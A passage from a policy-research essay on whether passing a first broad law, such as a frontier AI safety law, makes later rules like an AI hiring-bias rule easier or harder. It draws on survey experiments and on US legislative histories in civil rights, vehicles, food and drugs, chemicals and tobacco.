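|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online | Carbon tax, described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| The same group | Carbon tax, described as painful | 46% | 38% |
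| 802 people online | Carbon tax, with the green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same group | Carbon tax, with the pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 people online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| The same group | Social Security expansion | 59% | 41% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| The same group | Social Security expansion | 64% | 54% |

Support for the stronger policy fell in all eight comparisons in which the nudge addressed the same problem, though three of these falls (the two in the 800-person experiment and the last one) were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The stronger policy lost between 12% and 42% of its supporters. In the invented example of a frontier law that reassures voters, a loss of 10% was enough to leave the bias rule without a majority.

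The first policy can weaken support for the second only if people see both as answers to the same problem. In the fifth row, a pension nudge did not change support for a carbon tax, as it would have if people were just reluctant to approve two policies at once. A frontier law might therefore weaken support for the bias rule among people who think of both as "AI regulation", but it should hardly affect support for the energy-reporting rule.

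The effect also depended on order, since considering the carbon tax first did not reduce support for the green nudge, which averaged 86%. A demanding frontier AI law might therefore not reduce support for a modest later rule. A light law that requires only that a few developers publish safety plans could do more to reduce support for a later bias rule that imposes costs on thousands of employers. The parallel is loose because most voters would pay nothing directly under either AI rule, whereas the carbon tax would have raised their bills.

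Correcting people's beliefs about the nudge's effectiveness removed the crowding out. In the last experiment, with 757 people, 70% supported the carbon tax when they considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers added that the nudge would do little about total emissions, support for the tax went back up to 72%. It reached 73% when they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. The initial fall in this experiment was only marginally significant, so the size of the recovery is uncertain. Mistaken beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, because the nudge reduced support for the tax even among people who knew that the tax was more effective. Hagmann and colleagues suspect that people expect too much of the nudge because it seems to offer a painless solution.

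The equivalent message for AI would be a plain statement that the frontier law does not cover hiring software. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting a small action as a step towards a larger goal. This advice could backfire in a legislature, since companies opposed SB 53 partly because they saw it as a first step.

### Voluntary programmes and policies already in force

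Participants in the nudge experiments chose between proposals, whereas those in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) were told about action that companies had already taken. The experiments told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary programmes to reduce environmental harm. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In the 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies had joined.

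This study is more relevant to legislation than most because it included officials and activists. Its result also bears on frontier laws that make existing company practice a legal duty, as Anthropic said SB 53 would. Such a law applies to all the largest developers, so it meets the condition under which voluntary programmes were most reassuring. But it also adds penalties, and people may draw different conclusions from government action than from industry promises.

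Dana and Nadler (2019) found that corporate action can also increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. They studied announcements that companies were adopting practices such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, and asked about laws that would require those practices. The announcements may have increased support by drawing attention to problems that people had not thought of as matters for the law. Many voters may not have thought of hiring software that way either. Malhotra and colleagues, by contrast, had asked about strict rules in a field where people already expect regulation.

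Whether an earlier policy raises or lowers support for a later one may depend on how well people think the earlier one worked. For *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023), Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues surveyed Swiss voters just before a national vote on climate law in June 2021. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies whose features the researchers vary at random. Voters who thought existing subsidies and support programmes had been effective were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, particularly if they were conservative or did not care much about climate change. People with more electric car charging stations nearby were also more willing to accept a carbon price on transport.

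However, the researchers randomised only the design of the carbon price, not people's opinions of earlier policies. The result fits Volokh's argument that voters learn that government can run a policy, but it would also appear if people simply liked climate policy.

*Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, a survey experiment on a representative German sample, described policies more ambitious than those already in force. Support fell as the policies became more ambitious, and fell further when the description stressed higher carbon prices. Germans had lived with climate policy for years, so having a policy in place evidently doesn't stop people from minding the cost of the next one. But the experiment had no comparison group of Germans without existing policies, so it doesn't show whether they would have minded more.

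### The same-sex marriage ruling and what people think others think

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples nationwide had a right to marry. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the case to study whether a legal decision changes people's own opinions or only their idea of what other people think (the "perceived norm"). Volokh's attitude-altering mechanism works only if laws change people's own opinions.

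The experiment took place before the Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage. The researchers gave more than 1,600 people one of two articles, which presented a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage as either likely or unlikely, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. The prediction came from a fake expert panel, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. People who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought the public was more supportive of same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

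Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people five times before and after the real decision. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) reports that perceived support rose after the ruling but personal attitudes did not change. Separate data from different people at each date showed the same result. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* says the jump in perceived support was twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years and occurred among both liberals and conservatives.

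The surveys had no control group, because everyone in the country lived through the ruling at the same time. But perceived norms changed suddenly, so a slow trend is unlikely to explain the change. The short article changed personal opinions when people answered questions straight afterwards, but the real ruling did not, which is a reason for caution about all the experiments in this field.

Some evidence suggests that laws can change private feelings over a longer period. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed their own legislation. But states that were already becoming more tolerant were probably more likely to pass such laws.

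If a frontier AI law worked like the marriage ruling, it would convince people that others want AI regulated without making them want it more themselves. That could still help the bias rule, because legislators who misjudge public opinion might revise their estimate, and people tend to go along with what they believe others accept. But people would have to notice the law, and they may be less likely to notice an AI law than a Supreme Court decision on marriage. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research suggesting that few people know much about measures such as the EU's AI Act.

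### Support for a second AI rule

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people that a first AI law has passed changes their support for a second. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, instead varied the design of the rules. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias described one of three randomly chosen risks (disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online) to 1,310 people in the EU and the US, then asked them about both enacting and revisiting AI regulation. Disinformation and child safety affected conservatives' attitudes more than those of liberals, who already supported regulation more.

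Another of Abendroth-Dias's results bears on whether passing laws reassures people, although it compares places rather than randomly assigned groups. Americans were happier than Europeans with what their government had done about technology, even though the EU has regulated it more. If passing laws reliably satisfied people, we would expect the reverse, but Europeans may have wanted more regulation from the start.

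The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. One group could read a true account of a frontier law such as SB 53, a second could read the same account with a note that the law does not cover hiring, and a third could read nothing about AI law. All three groups would then say whether they support the bias rule, the energy-reporting rule and an unrelated proposal. About 1,300 people in each group, or 3,900 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 55% to 49.5%. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice that total. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts, since the marriage study gives reason to doubt that it would.

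Even a clear result would measure only public opinion, which has not been the main obstacle to AI legislation in Congress. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative the institute offered. Six months later, Congress had passed no such standards. Legislators also respond to donors, party leaders and the minority of voters who care enough about a subject to call them.

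A popular rule can fail because its supporters do nothing to help pass it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act on AI. Jobs and children were the strongest themes, and existential risk was the weakest. A bias rule for hiring software concerns jobs, so its supporters might be easier to mobilise than those of the frontier law, whichever comes first.

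## Case histories where later rules built on the first law

Histories of actual laws include the committee chairs, lobbyists and filibusters that experiments on voters leave out, but they have no comparison group. The US Congress passed a broad law in each of three fields (job discrimination, vehicles, and food and drugs), and narrower rules followed. The question in each case is whether the first law supplied something that the later rules could not have got elsewhere.

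### A commission that could not sue

President Kennedy sent Congress a civil rights bill in June 1963, after television had shown police in Birmingham, Alabama, attacking peaceful demonstrators. The bill banned discrimination in public places, in education and, under Title VII, in employment. Congress debated it for 534 hours, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which the act created to handle job discrimination complaints. It occupied the Senate for 60 working days, according to the U.S. Senate's *Civil Rights Filibuster Ended*. Ending the filibuster took 67 votes, which the Senate had never reached on a civil rights bill until June 10, 1964, when it voted 71 to 29. It then passed the bill 73 to 27, according to DocsTeach.

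The bill's supporters gave up most of the new commission's power to get that far. The EEOC's *Pre 1965* calls this perhaps the most serious compromise in the act. The commission could investigate a complaint and try to persuade the employer to settle. If that failed, the worker could sue, or the commission could refer a pattern of discrimination to the Justice Department. Civil rights groups called it a "toothless tiger". According to the EEOC's *1965–1971*, the commission had a staff of about 100 in its first year, mostly on loan from other agencies, and received 8,852 complaints against a forecast of 2,000. It could still file briefs in workers' lawsuits and document what employers were doing.

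Bills to strengthen the EEOC failed in 1966 and 1970. After hearings in 1971, Congress concluded that discrimination was "even more pervasive and tenacious" than it had assumed in 1964, according to the EEOC's *The 1970s*. Civil rights groups wanted the commission to have the power to order employers to stop discriminating without first going to court. The House voted 200 to 195 for court enforcement instead, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls.

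Another filibuster began in the Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* lists three attempts to end it, each needing two thirds of those voting. The first two failed, by 48 to 37 and 53 to 35. On February 15, 1972, senators voted 45 to 39 for an amendment to have the commission's general counsel take employers to federal court (Voteview gives the amendment's terms). The third attempt to end the filibuster succeeded a week later, by 73 to 21. *Court Views Equal Opportunity Act Broadly*, a newspaper report of the time, described the bill as a middle ground between liberals and Southerners and said the Nixon administration supported it.

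The commission's record of complaints gave Congress a reason to act, but senators already had that record when they voted the first two times. The 20 extra votes came after the compromise, although some of those senators may have been absent earlier. Openly opposing civil rights laws had also become riskier for Southern politicians, because many more Black citizens could vote in the South after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

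The 1972 act let the commission sue private employers and extended Title VII to state and local governments and to firms with at least 15 employees, down from 25. Congress thus fixed the most obvious defect of its first law within eight years, which counts against a strong one-shot view. But EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Mandates Equal Employment Opportunity* calls the act a partial victory, because the commission never got the power to issue orders itself. By 1977, the commission had 94,700 unresolved complaints.

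### Age, disability and genetic information

In 1964, the House rejected an amendment to the Civil Rights Act that would have banned age discrimination by 123 votes to 94, and the Senate rejected a similar one by 63 to 28, according to *The State of Age Discrimination and Older Workers in the U.S.* (Lipnic, 2018). Some historians think the sponsors meant to defeat the whole bill. Congress instead told the Secretary of Labor to study the problem. His 1965 report found that employers closed a quarter of all jobs to workers over 45 and half to those over 55, mostly because of untested assumptions about what older people could do.

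President Johnson proposed the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in January 1967, and the House passed it that December by 344 to 13. The Senate agreed without a recorded vote. Its prohibitions came word for word from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Johnson's *Statement by the President After Signing the Age Discrimination in Employment Act* (1967) traced the law directly to the study that the 1964 act had ordered.

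The first law's text and its study were therefore useful within three years, but its regulator, the EEOC, was not. The EEOC was so far behind that Congress gave the age law to the Labor Department, whose inspectors already enforced the minimum wage. President Carter moved age cases to the EEOC only in 1979, to end the duplication. The EEOC was still struggling, and it missed so many deadlines that Congress had to pass two more laws, in 1988 and 1990, to give workers more time to sue.

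Later rules can share an existing regulator's staff only if it has staff to spare. If a frontier AI agency received four times as many incident reports as it expected, it might be poorly placed to enforce a hiring-bias rule too, and legislators might reasonably look for another agency to do it.

Congress might have passed the age law even without Title VII, because it was passing a great deal of social legislation at the time. Johnson counted more than 50 other such measures in that year's session alone. Congress had also passed a narrow job law before it had Title VII to build on. In 1963, a year before the Civil Rights Act, it banned unequal pay for women and made the Labor Department responsible for enforcing the ban, as it later did with the age law.

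Protection for disabled workers took much longer. A 1973 law covered federal agencies, contractors and programmes that received federal money, but most private employers had no comparable duty until the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, 26 years after Title VII. Congress passed the final version by 377 to 28 in the House and 91 to 6 in the Senate. The act gave disabled workers the same enforcement procedures as Title VII, so the EEOC didn't have to design a new way to handle their complaints. But a well-organised disability movement prompted the act, after years of campaigning and suing under the 1973 law.

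The law on genetic information shows most clearly how existing law can both help and hinder a new rule. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill against genetic discrimination by health insurers in 1995, and a later version added employers. *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (Slaughter, 2013) reports that it took 13 years to pass. Drafters could borrow heavily from existing law. *Preempting Discrimination* (Roberts, 2010) notes that the final act uses the definitions of employer and employee from Title VII of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, and requires workers to complain to the EEOC before they sue. Negotiators also matched the penalties to those in the 1964 act and the disability law, after deciding that different ones would be unfair to insurers.

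Yet opponents also drew one of their main arguments from the existing laws. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce said repeatedly that the disability law, a 1996 health insurance law and various state laws already dealt with the problem. The EEOC had made this argument more plausible. In 1995 it advised employers that the disability law protected healthy people who carried a harmful mutation. It later sued a railway under that law for testing, or trying to test, 36 employees' genes without their consent, and settled for $2.2 million (EEOC, 2002). Slaughter replied that the advice was not binding and left gaps. Roberts points out that Congress broadened the disability law four months after passing the genetic law, so a slightly longer debate might have strengthened the opponents' case.

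The Senate passed versions of the bill unanimously in 2003 and 2005. Republican leaders in the House would not bring it to a vote, even when 242 members, a majority, had signed on to it. After Democrats won the House in 2006, the bill passed there by 420 to 3. Senator Tom Coburn then blocked it because he feared that workers could sue an employer twice over the same health benefits. He relented when a House staff member devised a "firewall" between the two parts of the bill. In spring 2008 the Senate passed it by 95 to 0 and the House by 414 to 1.

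The 2008 ban on genetic discrimination won votes much more easily than the Civil Rights Act did in 1964, when 29 senators tried to keep the filibuster going. But it took longer to pass than the Civil Rights Act, which became law about a year after Kennedy proposed it. Slaughter suspects that many senators voted for earlier versions of the ban only because they knew the House would stop them. The subjects also differ too much for a fair comparison. The 1964 bill threatened a whole system of racial segregation, whereas in 2008 both sides agreed that there was little evidence of widespread genetic discrimination, so the ban required few employers to change anything.

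Title VII lets workers challenge a practice that disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it, which lawyers call disparate impact. The genetic discrimination law does not allow such claims. Bias tests for hiring software mostly look for disparate impact, so an amendment that copied Title VII's procedures but left out these claims would be much less useful.

Another bill in the same field could borrow the same text and rely on the same agency for enforcement, but it lacked the votes to pass. Members of Congress introduced the Employment Non-Discrimination Act, which would have protected gay workers, in 1994. It lost in the Senate by one vote in 1996 and had still not passed by 2013, according to Roll Call's *ENDA Has Been Waiting 2 Decades for Passage* (2013).

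### From car crashes to fuel economy

In the mid-1960s nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Carmakers and police had mostly blamed drivers. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed the design of cars. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That summer the Senate passed a vehicle safety bill by 76 to 0 and the House by 371 to 0. GM's misconduct did much to help this first law pass so quickly.

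The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act allowed the government to set binding safety standards for new cars and created an agency to write them, which later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency issued about 20 standards in early 1967. It could work that fast partly because a narrower 1964 law had already produced safety requirements for cars the government bought. In this case a narrow law made a broad one easier to carry out, which is the reverse of the order in the first-step view.

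The next large rule concerned fuel economy rather than crashes. Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States in October 1973, petrol prices jumped, and drivers queued for fuel. President Ford at first sought a voluntary promise from carmakers to improve fuel economy. In December 1975 Congress went further and required each manufacturer's new cars to average 18 miles per gallon by 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. The Senate cleared the final bill by 58 to 40, but the bill also dealt with oil prices, so the vote does not measure support for the car standards alone.

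The second law came nine years after the first, and NHTSA administered it. This is about the closest historical precedent for giving an AI safety regulator a rule on energy use. NHTSA already knew the companies, their engineers and their production schedules, which a new energy agency would have needed time to learn. The 1975 law added the fuel standards to a 1972 statute under which NHTSA already regulated bumpers. In 1977 the agency set the standards for 1981 to 1984, which Congress had left open.

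But the oil embargo explains much better why Congress acted. Without it, there is little reason to think NHTSA's existence would have led Congress to legislate on fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency was also a candidate to run the program, since it was already testing cars for pollution and publishing their mileage, and the 1975 law left the measurements to it. NHTSA probably made the rule easier to administer and perhaps a little easier to pass. Because Congress had two regulators to choose from, the absence of either would have raised the shared set-up cost only modestly.

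The timing also counts against the idea that NHTSA had earned legislators' confidence. The agency had required that most 1974 cars either protect passengers automatically or not start until those in front had fastened their belts. Manufacturers chose the second option, drivers hated it, and in October 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require it. Congress passed the fuel law 14 months later and wrote the most important numbers into it, so legislators had less need to trust the agency's judgement.

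By then NHTSA was also making fewer new safety rules. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how it moved from setting standards to ordering recalls. Courts demanded detailed evidence for a standard that would push manufacturers towards new technology. In 1972, for instance, an appeals court sent back the rule on automatic protection because the agency had not specified its test dummy precisely enough. Judges were much more willing to uphold a recall, for which the agency needed to show only that a part was defective, and its lawyers and engineers learned that recalls succeeded more often.

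The 1966 act gave NHTSA the power to require safety devices without returning to Congress, but that power saved very little time on airbags. The agency first proposed automatic protection in 1969, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models, after Congress passed a law requiring them. NHTSA retreated from making such rules to relying on recalls, which can repair a faulty brake but can't put a new safety device in every car. An AI regulator could similarly retreat from rules that apply to every developer to investigations of single accidents.

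The fuel standards were harder to update than they had been to add to NHTSA's safety work. NHTSA lowered the requirement for several years in the 1980s at carmakers' request. From 1995 to 2001 Congress used annual spending bills to stop it from raising the standards, and the standard for cars stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon until the 2010 models. Congress did not order a large increase until 2007, 32 years after the original law. In 2025 it cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero.

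How far the precedent applies to AI depends on what the regulator inspects. A car's weight affects both its fuel use and what happens in a crash, so the same engineers can consider both. A frontier AI regulator's model testers would not have a similar advantage in assessing data centres' electricity use.

### Food and drugs: 1906, 1938 and 1962

Members of Congress began introducing national food and drug bills in 1879. For much of the time that followed, Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, collected evidence for them. From 1902 he fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers and recorded their symptoms. Magazine articles exposed fraudulent medicines in 1905, and in February 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meatpacking plants. The Senate passed the Pure Food and Drug Act that month by 63 to 4, and the House followed in June by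 241 to 17.

Wiley's bureau existed before the law it later enforced. Capacity came before regulation, much as Winter and Bullock recommend for AI, although nobody had planned it that way. The bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The 1906 act punished false labels and adulterated products, but a company did not have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on false labels covered statements about a medicine's ingredients but not its maker's claims of a cure. Congress amended the act the next year to cover those claims, but the amendment required the government to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which made many cases impossible to win. That requirement lasted for 26 years.

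In 1933 FDA officials helped draft a complete replacement, and Senator Royal Copeland took up the bill. To support it, the agency assembled an exhibition of products it could not legally stop, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Reporters called the exhibition the Chamber of Horrors. Medicine makers fought the bill, as did newspapers that depended on their advertising. Part of the delay came from an argument over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertisements. The commission was an existing regulator, and it and its allies in Congress slowed the new law by defending its jurisdiction.

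After more than four years, the bill had passed the Senate but not the House. In autumn 1937, a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA staff tracked down most of the remaining bottles, but their only legal ground was that the label called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

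President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. It required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, a requirement that had not been in the 1933 bill. The Secretary of Agriculture had recommended controls of this kind in a November 1937 report on the deaths. The FDA and its department already had a broad bill and years of evidence when the disaster struck, but the disaster led to the provision people now remember the act for and created much of the urgency to pass the bill.

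The third law began as an effort to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959, and in 1961 he introduced a bill that would have limited drug patents and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. By summer 1962 the bill was in serious trouble. Then the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused for over a year to let an American company sell thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. That August the Senate passed a drug bill by 78 to 0, and in September the House passed its version by 347 to 0.

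Thalidomide was a failure of safety, and the 1938 act already covered safety. The most important new requirement, proof that a drug works, had been in Kefauver's bill before the scandal and was only loosely related to it. Kefauver's limits on patents, which were even less related, did not survive. A disaster can evidently get a loosely related provision through Congress if someone has already drafted it, but the connection can't be too remote. An accident with a frontier model might help pass a rule on testing AI more generally, but would be less likely to help pass one on electricity.

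In 1962 the FDA gave the draft credibility and supplied the thalidomide story. Kelsey could delay thalidomide because the 1938 act let the agency ask for more evidence before a drug went on sale. *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, argues that its reviewers had begun in the 1950s to consider whether drugs worked, before any statute required it. Congress was in effect making existing practice compulsory, and it was relying on a regulator that had just had a public success.

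| Law | Campaign in Congress began | Scandal or disaster | President signed the law | Time from scandal to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug labelling | 1879 | *The Jungle*, February 1906 | June 1906 | About 4 months |
| Proof of safety | June 1933 | Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Proof of effectiveness | December 1959 | Thalidomide report, July 1962 | October 1962 | Under 3 months |

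The campaigns became much shorter, as the first-step view predicts. But the length of each depended mainly on when the scandal happened, and all three laws passed within months of one. The earlier laws may have made the later ones easier to pass, but not easy enough to pass without a catastrophe, even after 32 years with a food and drug statute and another 24 with a stronger one.

Comparing the United States with Britain and West Germany gives a rough check on whether the disaster alone was enough. Thalidomide harmed far more children in those two countries than in the United States, where Kelsey had kept it off the market. Neither country had an agency with the FDA's powers to review new drugs. Britain set up a voluntary review committee in 1963 and passed a comprehensive Medicines Act in 1968. West Germany did not pass a comprehensive act until 1976. If outrage had been enough, they should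 have acted first. Their doctors, drug industries and legislatures also differed from the American ones in many ways, so the comparison is not decisive, but it is good evidence that a disaster can lead to a law sooner when an agency is prepared and a bill is already pending.

### What would have happened without the first law

Of these cases, fuel economy would have changed least without the first law. The oil embargo would still have happened, and the Environmental Protection Agency or a new energy office could have run the standards. The standards might have started a year or two later, and the agency running them might have made more mistakes about what carmakers could build.

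A ban on age discrimination also seems likely to have come without Title VII, since the Labor Department could enforce it with its own inspectors. But the 1964 act called for the study that led to the ban, and it gave drafters prohibitions to copy that they would otherwise have had to write and defend. The 1972 amendments are different because they strengthened the EEOC and could not have existed without it. They show that Congress can repair a weak regulator, but they provide little evidence about whether having a regulator helps Congress legislate on a new subject.

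The drug laws give the first-step view its best support. In 1937 and 1962, events made Congress briefly willing to act, and people who already knew the subject could use the opportunity. But people could gain that knowledge without a broad statute. Kefauver's staff wrote the 1962 bill in a Senate subcommittee, and Wiley gathered his evidence before 1906 with almost no regulatory powers. A government could prepare for an AI accident by paying experts to study hiring software and keep a draft rule up to date, whether or not it had passed a frontier AI law.

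These three cases don't show how likely a broad first law is to lead to later rules. They are well known because the later rules passed, and people looking for precedents tend to choose them. A researcher could find the same three examples whether broad laws led to further rules 10% of the time or 90%. Other cases would leave a different impression. Congress's first cigarette-labelling law, for example, stopped states from requiring stronger warnings on packets.

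Failed bills are easier to overlook than successful ones. In the autumn of 1972, the year the EEOC gained its power to sue, supporters of a federal Consumer Protection Agency tried three times to end debate in the Senate. They had plenty of precedents, including vehicle safety and several other consumer laws. According to the U.S. Senate's list, the two closest votes were 55 to 32 and 52 to 30, each three short of the required two thirds. Congress never created the agency. To estimate how often a first law leads to a second, a researcher would have to list broad laws as they passed, before anyone knew what would follow, and count later bills that failed as carefully as those that passed.

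## Case histories where the first law held later rules back

Early laws on chemicals, cigarettes, employee benefits and online platforms each blocked later rules, some of which a legislature or agency had already adopted. The evidence that the first law caused the outcome is better here than in the success stories. When a court strikes down a rule, it identifies the clause in the earlier law that blocked it, so there is less need to guess what would have happened without that law.

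### Chemicals already on the market

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality proposed a general law on dangerous chemicals in 1971. The House and Senate each passed bills in 1972 and 1973, but disputes over screening, costs and the law's relationship to other laws held up a final version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. Several pollution scandals, including one over industrial chemicals in the Hudson River, helped end the deadlock. President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976.

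The Toxic Substances Control Act made companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before they produced a new chemical. They could keep selling an existing chemical unless the agency showed that it posed an "unreasonable risk". *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2009), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reports that about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. The agency often had no data on them. To make a company test a chemical, the EPA first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, or that companies made a lot of it and people were substantially exposed. Each testing rule could take 2 to 10 years, and by 2009 such rules covered only about 200 chemicals.

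Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. The EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. A court would set the rule aside unless "substantial evidence" supported it, a stricter test than courts apply to most agency rules.

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because the dangers were well known. It started work in 1979 and banned most asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits. The ban would cost an estimated $450 million to $800 million, or very roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the ban.

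Judge Smith (1991) gave several reasons for the ruling in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action, when the act required it to estimate the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the mildest. It had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, then used the uncounted lives saved after that to justify very high costs. For asbestos pipe, it expected to save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. It had not assessed the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. It had also waited until the hearings were over to disclose one of its main methods of estimating exposure. The court did accept the EPA's decision to use the act against a problem that affected many industries.

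The ruling left in place a ban on new uses of asbestos, and the EPA still enforces that ban. But the agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of the act before Congress amended it in 2016. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy* counts only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, including asbestos, that the EPA had partly regulated since 1976. Congress had ordered the agency to regulate one of the other four.

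Yet Congress kept adding to the act while its central provisions did little. It added sections on asbestos in schools in 1986, radon in 1988, lead paint in 1992, school environments in 2007 and formaldehyde in wood products in 2010, and it restricted mercury in 2008. The first-step view predicts narrow later rules like these, although each needed a new vote of Congress and most could have been separate laws. The formaldehyde section required the EPA to set emission standards, perhaps because nobody expected the agency to manage this under its general powers. The act thus failed to make it easier for an agency to act alone, the first of the four senses of "easier", but it may have made it easier for a legislature to pass a rule as an amendment, the second sense.

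In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) uses internal EPA records to argue that the asbestos ban failed because the EPA undercounted its benefits, not because of the act's cost test, which critics mostly blamed. Officials ignored risks to the general population, left out some known harms, assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure and refused to put a monetary value on the lives saved. Rothschild argues that standard methods of the time would have shown benefits greater than the costs. After lobbying by the asbestos industry, the White House budget office made the EPA refer the problem to the workplace safety agency, which caused much of the ten-year delay.

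If Rothschild is right, the ban could have survived under the original act had EPA prepared its case better. But an agency that thinks its powers are useless will stop using them, and in 1994 EPA officials told Congress's auditors that, because of the ruling, they would most likely not attempt another comprehensive ban.

### How the chemicals law changed after 40 years

The states eventually created the pressure for reform. The 1976 act preempted state rules on a chemical only after the EPA had regulated it, and even then a state could ban the chemical outright. Since the EPA regulated so little, states could regulate most chemicals themselves. By the 2010s they had more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards. A toymaker cannot easily make different toys for different states, so Hasbro removed the chemical BPA from all its products after Maine restricted it. The chemical industry began to ask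 Congress for uniform federal rules.

Congress amended the act in 2016 with support from both parties. Democrats got the changes they thought the asbestos ban had needed. The EPA would now decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering costs, and it no longer had to choose the least burdensome measure. In return, Democrats accepted wider preemption of state law. If the EPA finds that a particular use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states may not restrict that use, except through restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016. Rothschild thinks this was a bad trade because an administration friendly to industry can define risks narrowly, find them reasonable and thereby block state restrictions too.

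In March 2024 the EPA used its revised powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the main commercial type of asbestos. The next year the Trump administration said it would delay and review the ban, but dropped that plan three weeks later, according to E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban because no challenger had established standing, which requires a party to show it has suffered or will suffer harm. The industry associations had devoted only a sentence or two to standing, and the steelworkers' union and public health groups, who wanted a stronger rule, also failed to establish it. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, therefore did not decide whether the EPA's evidence was good enough. The ban stands with its gaps, as Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban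 Stands*, and it still doesn't cover older asbestos in buildings.

The 2016 reform removed the words that reformers blamed for the 1991 defeat but kept the substantial-evidence test, and another decision suggests that this left part of the problem in place. Two months earlier, different judges of the same court had struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. They held that the agency had made legal errors and lacked substantial evidence, even though the first Trump administration had found in 2020 that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk to health, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to have far-reaching effects on how the EPA regulates chemicals.

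The reform also gave the EPA more work than it could do on time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that since 2016 the agency had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals, partly because it had not planned its staffing well.

### Cigarette warnings and advertising

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within six months the Federal Trade Commission had issued a rule that would have required every cigarette packet and advertisement to carry a warning that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases. States were considering their own requirements. The tobacco industry had opposed warnings, but it preferred one mild federal warning to the Commission's rule or separate state requirements.

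The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 gave the tobacco industry most of what it wanted. From 1966, packets had to say that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The Act barred anyone from requiring a different health statement on packets or any health statement in advertisements, so the Federal Trade Commission's stronger rule never took effect.

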